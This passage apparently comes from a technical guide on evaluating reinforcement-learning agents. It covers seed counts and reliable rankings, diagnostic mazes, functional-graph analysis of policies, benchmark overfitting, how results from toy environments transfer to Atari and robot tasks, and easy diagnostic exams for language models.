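Even with good statistics, reliable rankings may take too much computation. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen classic environments. They treated these results as the truth and drew smaller samples from them to simulate ordinary studies.

When all environments had equal weight, the intervals weren't reliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm-environment pair. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more if no algorithm was clearly better than the rest. For eight algorithms and fourteen environments, 1,000 seeds per pair means 112,000 runs. If each run took an hour, they would take almost 13 years on a single processor.

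Jordan and colleagues also object that a ranking doesn't explain why one algorithm does better than another. They surveyed 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 91% compared performance on benchmarks, but only 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. They argue that researchers should supplement benchmarks with such experiments, and that benchmarks are still useful for checking that an idea works outside carefully controlled conditions.

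Their example compares two ways to explore a grid of four connected rooms. One goal, 10 steps from the start, gives a reward of 5, and a second goal, 17 steps from the start, gives 10. One method adds a bonus of β/√n for an action the agent has taken n times in the current state. The other starts more episodes from states the agent has rarely visited.

The researchers asked whether these methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the states the agent often visits. They ran each algorithm 100 times and compared the learned policy's values with the best attainable values across the whole grid. The exploration methods improved the policy over a larger part of the grid, especially when they changed the starting state. None came close to the best values, possibly because the step size did not shrink during training.

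Further experiments showed how the bonus method fails. With a small β, the agent tended to settle for the nearby goal, while with β = 5 it practically ignored the real rewards until the bonuses had faded. The method based on starting states spent more time in the far room at both values of β tested. A ranking by return might have favoured either method, depending on β, without revealing these behaviours.

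The best reply on cost comes from Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*. Two of its authors, Adam White and Martha White, also worked on Jordan and colleagues' critique. They first simulated 10,000 ordinary studies that tuned four algorithms separately for each environment. These are the shares that ranked the algorithms incorrectly:

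| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Cart-pole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They then required each algorithm to use one setting for all six environments. Three runs per environment were enough to choose the setting, because the choice used evidence from all six. They evaluated each algorithm 250 times per environment with its chosen setting. All 10,000 simulated studies found the correct overall ranking. Each study would have taken 1,762 hours of processor time, less than the 2,208 hours for separate tuning with ten runs.

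This shows that researchers can rank algorithms reliably with a practical amount of computation when the environments are small. But the method ranks each algorithm by how well a single setting works across all the environments, not by how well the algorithm can do on a particular task. The rankings on individual environments were less consistent, and even the overall ranking became very unstable when the researchers chose settings using only two of the six environments. The method also doesn't answer the second objection, because it doesn't show why an algorithm wins.

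Diagnostic tests require far fewer runs when they produce large differences between algorithms. If all five agents trained with one algorithm pass and all five trained with another fail, the evidence of a difference is strong. If both algorithms were equally likely to pass, the probability of that exact result would be at most 1 in 1,024. Smaller differences require many runs. If 80% of one algorithm's agents pass and 50% of the other's do, the designer needs about 40 runs of each algorithm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

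### From a low score to its cause

Once the failure is reliable, the designer changes one thing at a time. In the lamp-and-tile maze, the main checks are:

| Possible cause | What to change | What supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Train ten times as long | The score in the 10% tile test rises |
| Bug | Remove the tile and the corridor, so that the lamp is visible at the junction | The agent still fails this trivial task |
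| Poor setting | Try other settings, then confirm the best with new seeds | The agent now passes reliably |
| Poor memory | Show the lamp at every step | The agent passes only with the lamp in view |
| Learning from rewards | Train the same network to copy a policy that uses the lamp | The copy passes |

An agent whose training curve is flat may still need more training. It may stay at 0.9 for a long time because it follows the tile, and only later start using the lamp. The designer should therefore decide in advance how much extra training to allow.

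A poor setting can make an algorithm fail on only some seeds, which can look like a weakness of the algorithm itself. In their 2024 study, Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 250 times on cart-pole with default settings. About 70% of runs had returns near 20, and the rest had returns near 250. On Puddle World, reducing the step size increased the share of good runs without improving the good runs themselves. Varying the step size would therefore show whether a mix of passes and failures comes from the algorithm or from an unsuitable step size.

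Replacing a component tests a more specific explanation. Wu (2024), in *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at MIT, recommends adding the same modification to several algorithms and comparing each with its original version. If a new memory improves both A2C and PPO, that is more convincing evidence that the memory caused the improvement than if A2C with the new memory beats PPO with the old one. Everything else must stay the same, including the network's width and the number of parallel environments, since both can change the score.

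After a repair, the designer repeats the original test with new seeds. The repair should raise the score in the condition that failed and leave scores in the other conditions about the same. If every score rises, the change may simply have improved learning in general.

### Mapping every move of a policy

In a small grid, the designer can also inspect what a trained policy would do from every cell. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, did this for agents that were rewarded only when they reached whichever goal cell they were given. On an open 8 × 8 grid, 20 agents trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds reached the goal in 44% of cases on average, with individual agents ranging from 26% to 67%.

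For a fixed goal, a policy without random moves sends the agent from each cell to exactly one next cell. These moves, drawn as arrows, form a functional graph. Because the grid is finite, every path eventually reaches the goal, gets stuck in one cell or repeats a loop. The cells that lead to the same ending form that ending's basin.

For example, in a corridor of six cells with the goal in cell 4, a policy might move right from cells 1 and 3 and left from cells 2, 5 and 6. An agent that starts in cell 3, 5 or 6 reaches the goal, while one that starts in cell 1 or 2 moves back and forth between those two cells forever. The agent succeeds from three of the five starting cells, a success rate of 60%, and the graph shows that the loop between cells 1 and 2 causes all the failures.

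Dash defines local goal support as the share of the goal's neighbours from which the policy moves into the goal. If it is 0, the agent can never reach the goal from another cell, because its last move must start from a neighbour. But high local support does not guarantee success. In the corridor it is 1, because the policy moves into the goal from both neighbours, yet the agent still fails from two starting cells.

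Low support predicted failure well. Dash flagged goals with support of at most 0.5 and counted a goal as failed if the agent reached it from fewer than 25% of starting cells. On the main 8 × 8 grid, 92.1% of the flagged goals failed, and 92.9% of all failed goals had been flagged. The rule performed similarly on a larger grid, on one with a narrow passage and with other training methods.

The whole graph shows what happens to the agents that don't arrive. Dash sorted 7,760 graphs, one for each combination of trained agent and goal, into four types:

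| Type of graph | Share of graphs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Most cells lead to the goal | 17.4% | 94.4% |
| One wrong ending captures at least half of the cells | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Several endings divide the cells | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Other mixed cases | 4.0% | 55.4% |

These types suggest different repairs. If most cells lead into one loop, the designer can examine the value estimates around it. If the cells next to the goal don't lead into it, training on more episodes that start near the goal may help.

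The graph shows where the agent fails but not why it learned those moves. Dash trained each agent for only 500 episodes, while an 8 × 8 grid has 4,032 possible start-goal pairs. At least 87% of the pairs therefore never began a training episode, so too little training could explain many of the failures. Redrawing the graphs after longer training would test this. The method also requires a finite set of states and a deterministic policy and environment. For a recurrent agent, the designer would have to include the network's memory in the state, which usually makes a complete map impractical.

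### Overfitting to the test

An algorithm can also pass because its designer has adapted it to the test. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) calls this environment overfitting. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" for Mountain Car could have the optimal policy built in and beat every competitor that has to learn. More often, researchers adapt an algorithm unintentionally by trying many settings and designs on the same simulator. New seeds don't solve the problem, because the environment stays the same.

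According to Wu, traffic lights with fixed timing ranked fifth of six methods on a standard benchmark. On a set of intersections modelled on Salt Lake City, with 164 configurations, they ranked first, ahead of all the deep reinforcement-learning methods.

As a remedy, Whiteson and colleagues propose drawing new environments from a family for each evaluation. In the open version, designers know the family and can practise on as many members as they like, but they don't know which ones the test will use. In the secret version, they receive only a few examples, and a neutral organiser keeps the rest hidden. Secrecy also prevents designers from adapting an algorithm to the family itself, but it is hard to maintain for long, so it suits competitions better than continuing research.

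Whiteson and colleagues tested the open version with variants of Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World that changed the noise, the starting states and the scale of the observations. They tuned each algorithm on 25 variants and tested it on 100 new ones. An algorithm that adjusted its tile coding to the observed range beat one with a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and roughly matched one that received the correct range in advance. On a single environment, the designer could have set the correct range by hand, so adapting would have shown no benefit. They acknowledge that they chose the variants to favour adaptation.

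A family of lamp-and-tile mazes could vary the corridor's length, the lamp's colours and which colour stands for which arm. The pairing of colours and arms must stay fixed during an agent's training and testing, or the lamp would carry no information. The designer should solve every variant and run the reference policies on it, because a careless change could leak the cue or make the task impossible. The designer should also keep the results for each corridor length separate, since an average over the family could hide the length at which memory fails.

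## How much realism to give up for a clear diagnosis

Realism makes an agent's failure harder to diagnose because it adds possible causes, but results from a less realistic test environment may not hold elsewhere. If an agent fails in a simulated warehouse with camera images, slipping wheels and delayed rewards, any of these features may be responsible. If it fails in a corridor of ten cells instead, there are few possible causes, but the designer can't be sure that the same failure would occur in the warehouse.

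Realism quickly increases the computing time needed for a diagnosis. Suppose five features could each lower the score: images, noise, delayed rewards, hidden velocities and irrelevant objects. Testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 versions of the environment, or 960 runs with 30 seeds each. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) introduced a testbed of toy environments in which a DQN run took about 35 seconds on one laptop core. At that speed, 960 runs take about nine hours. In the same paper, a DQN run on an Atari game took four processor-days, so the same experiment would take more than ten years on one processor.

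Designers can safely remove a feature only if doing so doesn't change how the weakness lowers the score, and features can interact. In one of Rajan and colleagues' toy tasks, the agent pushes an object toward a target, and the designer sets the largest push allowed and how long each push lasts. The best value of one setting falls as the other rises, so an experiment that varied only the largest push allowed would find a value that is best only for the duration it used.

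### Looking realistic and sharing a mechanism

An environment can look like the real task without sharing the mechanism that causes the failure. In the Atari game Space Invaders, a shot hits an enemy ship many steps after the agent fires. An agent that learns from its most recent observations may give part of the credit to irrelevant moves it made in between. A chain of states with a delayed reward produces the same misplaced credit. For studying delay, the chain is a better model of Space Invaders than a detailed shooting game in which every shot hits immediately.

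The designer can test whether failures in the delayed chain and Space Invaders have the same cause by applying the same fix in both. If adding a memory of recent actions solves the chain but doesn't help in Space Invaders, delay is probably not the main problem in the game.

Osband and colleagues compared their experiments to unit tests. A small test doesn't show that a whole system works, but it can quickly show that one part is broken. Rajan and colleagues found such a fault in a version of the software library Ray, where DQN learned but Rainbow did not. They switched off Rainbow's components one at a time on a toy task with images. Only removing "noisy nets", which add adjustable noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration, restored good performance. Ray's implementation of noisy nets was broken, and the fault also appeared in more complex environments.

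One objection to small environments is that they may reward tricks that don't scale. An agent can count its visits to every cell of a deep sea grid, but it may never see exactly the same camera image twice. Another is that some weaknesses appear only in larger tasks. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that their toy pushing task doesn't reproduce how a robot's joints affect one another. They also warn that toy environments are likely to miss small differences between algorithms and can't supply the settings for a larger task, which may need a bigger network and more stored experience.

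### The same difficulty in toy and complex environments

Rajan and colleagues compared how the same difficulties affect agents in toy and complex environments. Their discrete toy tasks have eight states and eight actions. The designer can delay each reward by a set number of steps, or send the agent to a random state with a set probability. They added the same delays and noise to four Atari games. They also varied the duration and range of actions on three simulated robots.

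The Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly the settings rank by score in the two environments. It is 1 if the orders are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 comparisons and positive in four of the other five. If each comparison had five settings, as the toy experiment on delay did, unrelated orders would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time, or in about three of the 24 comparisons.

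This is good evidence that the difficulties have similar effects in both kinds of environment, but it doesn't show that algorithms rank in the same order in both. Longer delays could lower every algorithm's score in both environments, giving a perfect correlation each time, even if the algorithm that performs best under delay in the toy task performs worst under delay in the game.

The only correlation of 0 came from DQN with added delays on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Rajan and colleagues suggest that Breakout already has long delays between an action and its reward, so a few more steps make little difference. Added delays hurt performance most in Q*bert, which seems to have the shortest built-in delays of the four games. A realistic environment can therefore already contain a difficulty when the designer's setting for it is zero.

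Some less obvious effects also carried over. A little noise sometimes improved scores in both the toy and Atari environments, probably because random transitions helped agents that explored too little. In the toy pushing task, agents performed best when each action lasted an intermediate time. Tuning this duration on the simulated robots sometimes doubled the score, even though experts had chosen the default values. The toy task showed that action duration was worth tuning, but the designer still had to find the best value on each robot.

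### Repeating an Atari study on small tasks

Rainbow adds six components to DQN, and its original 2018 study measured their value on Atari games. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) examines whether smaller tasks would have led to the same conclusions. It estimates that five runs of an agent on all 57 games take 34,200 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, testing Rainbow and the six versions that each lack one component would take about 27 years on one processor.

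*Revisiting Rainbow* used four classic control tasks, including Mountain Car and cart-pole, and five MinAtar games, which reproduce the main rules of Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. It tested each of Rainbow's components by adding it to DQN and by removing it from Rainbow. Ten runs gave inconclusive results on the control tasks, so the number was increased to 100. Even the slowest of these tasks took less than two hours per run on an ordinary processor.

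An agent with all six components was again the best general choice. One component, distributional reinforcement learning, was less consistently useful. It estimates the range of possible returns instead of only their average. The Atari study had found it useful, but adding it to DQN lowered performance on Acrobot and on the MinAtar game Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised performance, as on Mountain Car, but agents without it did poorly on Lunar Lander.

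Small tasks can also make a good method look ineffective, and a researcher who used only those tasks might abandon it. Munchausen reinforcement learning adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy's probability of choosing the action taken. Combined with the IQN algorithm, it had set a new record on Atari. In Obando-Ceron and Castro's experiments, it gave little improvement on the classic control tasks, and the combination with IQN didn't clearly help on MinAtar either.

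The size of the task can even change which algorithm does better. Rainbow represents possible returns with 51 fixed values, and a newer version lets the network choose the values. The original did better on the control tasks, while the newer version did better on every MinAtar game except Freeway. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that the newer version works better with convolutional networks, which they used only for MinAtar. If so, the control tasks can't reveal this interaction.

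The most useful result in "Revisiting Rainbow" came from testing a finding from small tasks on Atari. DQN usually learns with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would, but on every small task it learned much better with squared errors. The original DQN had also used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the network's weights) from the one in the small-task experiments, so "Revisiting Rainbow" compared both losses with both optimizers on 60 Atari games.

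Squared-error loss with the newer optimizer, Adam, did better on most games than the original combination of Huber loss and RMSProp. With RMSProp, however, Huber loss tended to do better. The improvement seen on the small tasks was therefore real, but the larger experiment showed that it depended on the optimizer. Obando-Ceron and Castro already knew which six components to test, and they point out that confirming a known result is easier than discovering it.

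### Two robots called Hopper

If realism guaranteed that results carry over, results from one realistic version of a task should hold in another. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. OpenAI's Gym and DeepMind's Control Suite each include a version built on the same physics simulator.

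| | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Four parts, three controllable joints | One more part and one more joint |
| Reward | Bonuses for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small cost for force | Between 0 and 1 at each step |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues, with no reward while the robot is down |

Researchers trained three reward-based algorithms, with 30 seeds each, on two versions of the Hopper task. SAC, or soft actor-critic, learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the environment will do next. On Gym's version, SAC solved the task and the two model-based algorithms did as well or better. On DeepMind's version, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward. The choice of version would therefore change which algorithms a researcher recommended.

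Ending the episode after a fall can't explain most of the difference in scores between Gym's Hopper and DeepMind's, even though it spares the agent from learning how to get up. When Voelcker and colleagues removed this rule from Gym's version, MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. They didn't test DeepMind's extra joint and different reward separately. A designer could find the cause by adding each alone to Gym's version. Model-based learning in general isn't the cause, since TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on DeepMind's Hopper.

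The rule about falling did matter for a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which learns without a task reward by looking for behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. In the original study on Gym's Hopper, it discovered various hops and other movements. On DeepMind's version, the robot immediately collapsed into one of several distinct poses and stayed there. Poses are easy to tell apart, and a robot that falls in this version can hold one for the rest of the episode. Much of DIAYN's apparent ability to discover movements had come from Gym's rule, which made lying still impossible.

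Results transfer less well between the two Hoppers than between a delayed chain and an Atari game, even though the Hoppers look more alike. Scores on one Hopper are therefore weak evidence about hopping robots in general.

### Learning rules discovered in grid worlds

Researchers have also used small environments to discover new learning algorithms, which is a harder test of transfer than ranking existing ones. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to act as the learning rule for other agents. The resulting rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

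Each agent produces a policy and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. LPG uses the agent's rewards, the probabilities of its chosen actions and these numbers to compute updates to both the policy and the numbers. Many agents learn with LPG in different environments, and training adjusts LPG to raise their later returns. LPG never receives the observations or the identity of the actions, so it can't memorise a maze and works with any set of actions.

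The training environments were ten kinds of grid world, none larger than 13 × 13 cells, and five delayed chains. In a delayed chain, the first action determines whether the agent receives 1 or −1 at the end. Although nothing in LPG's design required it to estimate future rewards, the 30 numbers came to contain nearly the same information as a value function, and LPG also learned a form of bootstrapping.

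LPG beat A2C, a human-designed algorithm, on most of the toy environments it was trained in. On Atari, it trained agents that outscored humans on 14 games, but overall it did worse than A2C. This supports the use of small tests, because a rule discovered only in toy environments can train agents to play games with complex images. It also shows that an advantage in toy environments may not carry over to those games.

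Adding more kinds of toy environment improved LPG's results on Atari, and the delayed chains helped significantly. These chains look nothing like Atari games, so they probably helped because they share a mechanism with the games. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) obtained similar transfer by searching through formulas for a value-based agent's learning target. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard form of bootstrapping, when it started from scratch on simple control tasks and grid worlds. Starting from DQN, it found two improved algorithms that also worked on Atari.

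In a later project called DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) discovered learning rules in richer environments. They trained one rule on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments, made up of those games plus the varied levels of ProcGen and the three-dimensional worlds of DMLab-30. The rules matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks and worked in games that neither had been trained on, including NetHack and Sokoban. Performance improved with the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience.

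LPG did worse than A2C on Atari, while DiscoRL was competitive with the best algorithms designed by people. Richer environments therefore appear to produce better rules, but the two projects also differed in method and amount of training. A fairer comparison would use the same method and number of steps to discover one rule in 103 grid worlds and another in 103 video games.

*GREMLIN* (2026) explores a source of variety that takes fewer resources by applying DiscoRL's method to environments that are random neural networks. It trained a rule on 16 of these environments for 224.8 million steps and then used the rule to train new agents. It is still unclear whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. Random networks can supply unlimited variety, but a mechanism such as delay appears in them only by design or by chance.

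### Larger environments with a known optimum

The Synthetic Monitoring Environments of Pleiss and colleagues start from a chosen optimal policy, so a designer can enlarge them and still know the best possible score. Each state and action is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses the lengths of the lists. After each action, the environment shifts the state and folds any value outside this range back into it. This keeps the states evenly spread, so an agent can't end up confined to a small region.

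The environment calculates the reward in two steps:

similarity = 1 − average absolute difference from the best action

reward = max(0, 4 × (similarity − 0.75))

A similarity of 0.9 therefore earns 0.6. Pleiss and colleagues subtract 0.75 because an agent that always chose 0.5 would have that similarity on average, and they expect such an agent to earn nothing. However, the formula replaces negative values with 0 at each step, so the agent's good guesses earn rewards that its bad guesses don't cancel. Over an episode of 100 steps, this agent would average 25 points with one action variable and about 12 with the default four. Running it as a reference policy would show what score to use as the baseline.

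They tested PPO, SAC and TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method that learns a single action for each state, with ten seeds each:

| Algorithm | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Copes best with long intervals between rewards | Suffers most when only nearly correct actions earn a reward |
| SAC | Copes best with many state and action variables | Handles long intervals between rewards less well than PPO |
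| TD3 | Does very well on simple settings | Declines fastest as the number of variables grows |

A test at a single size could therefore favour TD3 just before its performance drops. Pleiss and colleagues present these results as a check that the environments behave as expected, not as new findings about the algorithms.

They also tested the trained agents on states outside the range from 0 to 1. Performance fell by an average of 1.38% just outside that range and 5.10% in the farthest region. The losses varied widely between experiments, and agents that had performed better inside the range tended to lose more, perhaps because the weaker agents had learned little that could be lost. These losses are small compared with those in the lava world, where moving the bridge by one cell turned success into failure. The best action in the synthetic environments changes gradually from state to state,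 while one step at the edge of the lava can be fatal.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their environments leave out such abrupt changes, along with narrow passages between regions and rare extreme events. The environments also never require the agent to plan. Increasing the number of variables makes the environment larger but doesn't add these mechanisms.

### Easy questions for language models

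Designers of tests for language models also have to trade realism against clear diagnosis. Difficult exams resemble expert work but combine many skills, so a wrong answer can have many causes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) instead uses questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had answered incorrectly. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

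The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, which helps show whether a model fails on a skill or only on one wording. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Most of that drop could come from occasional random errors. If the stricter score requires four correct answers and errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will succeed in 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, of cases. The drop still matters to anyone who needs a model to be right every time.

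Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which narrows down the cause but doesn't identify it. A model that miscounts the mugs may have missed one, counted one twice or failed to see the steam. The scores also don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models were likely to get wrong. They published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to adapt a model to the exam.

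*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests vision more narrowly, with tasks such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in an image. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved only three problems, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance, but each task has only five problems. A model that solves none of the five could still have a true success rate of up to about 45%, so results on individual tasks are weak evidence about which visual skill is missing.

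Grid worlds and similar games can test language models as agents, because each action changes what the model faces next. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gave language models the lava world, where a designer can check every move against the optimal policy. But the model has to understand the grid from a written description, so a wrong move could come from misreading the layout or from planning badly. Asking the model only which cells in the same layout contain lava would separate the two errors.

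*Witness* (2026) uses interactive puzzle games to separate the ability to handle new layouts from the ability to work out new rules. It trained a model on fixed sets of boards and then tested it on unfamiliar boards with the same rules. The model improved on the unfamiliar boards too, and the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar boards didn't grow with training. The model had therefore learned more than a list of moves. Because success on new boards doesn't show that the model can work out new rules, *Witness* mainly varies the rules.

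The amount of training also affected the results. In one game, the model completed an average of 1.19 levels before training, 6.44 after ten training steps and 3.75 after thirty. Testing only after thirty steps would have missed just over half of the improvement measured after ten.

### From a small test to a realistic trial

The safest approach is to add realism in stages, so that each new failure has few possible causes. For example, a designer could extend the lamp-and-tile maze into a warehouse task, where a robot reads a parcel's label when it picks the parcel up, then drives to one of two loading bays. A sign between the bays usually points to the correct bay but is sometimes out of date. The label corresponds to the lamp, and the sign to the tile.

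| Stage | What to run | Result that sends the designer back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Smallest environment | The lamp-and-tile maze, with its reference policies and control | A reference policy misses its calculated score, or an algorithm that should pass fails: correct the environment or the code |
| 2. Larger, with a known optimum | Longer corridors and more lamp colours, each with its own arm | The score doesn't fall as memory becomes harder, or the predicted ranking reverses: return to stage 1 and revise the explanation |
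| 3. One realistic feature at a time | Camera images, then slipping wheels, then other robots | A repair that worked before stops working: build a small test with only the weakness and the new feature |
| 4. Two realistic simulators | Warehouses built by different teams | The conclusions disagree: change one simulator step by step into the other until the result changes |
| 5. Realistic trial | Real parcels, with a person ready to stop the robot | The robot fails in a new way: return to stage 1 with the new weakness |

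The designer should write down a prediction before each stage. Suppose a new memory raises the maze score from 0.1 to 1.0 when the tile is usually wrong. The prediction for stage 3 would be that the memory also helps a robot with a camera when the sign is usually wrong. If it doesn't, the designer can repeat the maze's controls with the robot, first keeping the label in view for the whole journey and then removing the sign.

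Combinations of features need a separate check. The robot may cope with camera images and slipping wheels separately but fail when it has both, because a slip blurs the image just as the robot reads the label. After testing each feature alone, the designer should turn them all on. If only this full version fails, removing one feature at a time will show which ones are necessary for the failure. With five features, this takes at most 11 versions besides the original: five with one feature, one with all five and five with one feature missing.

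The small test can be right even when there is a failure at stage 4. For example, one simulator may let the robot reread the label by turning around, so the robot doesn't need memory. The designer should then find out which simulator matches the real warehouse before changing the algorithm.

The realistic trial needs enough deliveries to reveal rare mistakes. If the sign is wrong for one parcel in 50, a trial of 100 deliveries will include only about two that distinguish a robot that remembers the label from one that follows the sign. The designer can add more of these deliveries by deliberately setting the sign wrong for more parcels, as in the maze. Even then, 300 correct deliveries in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%.
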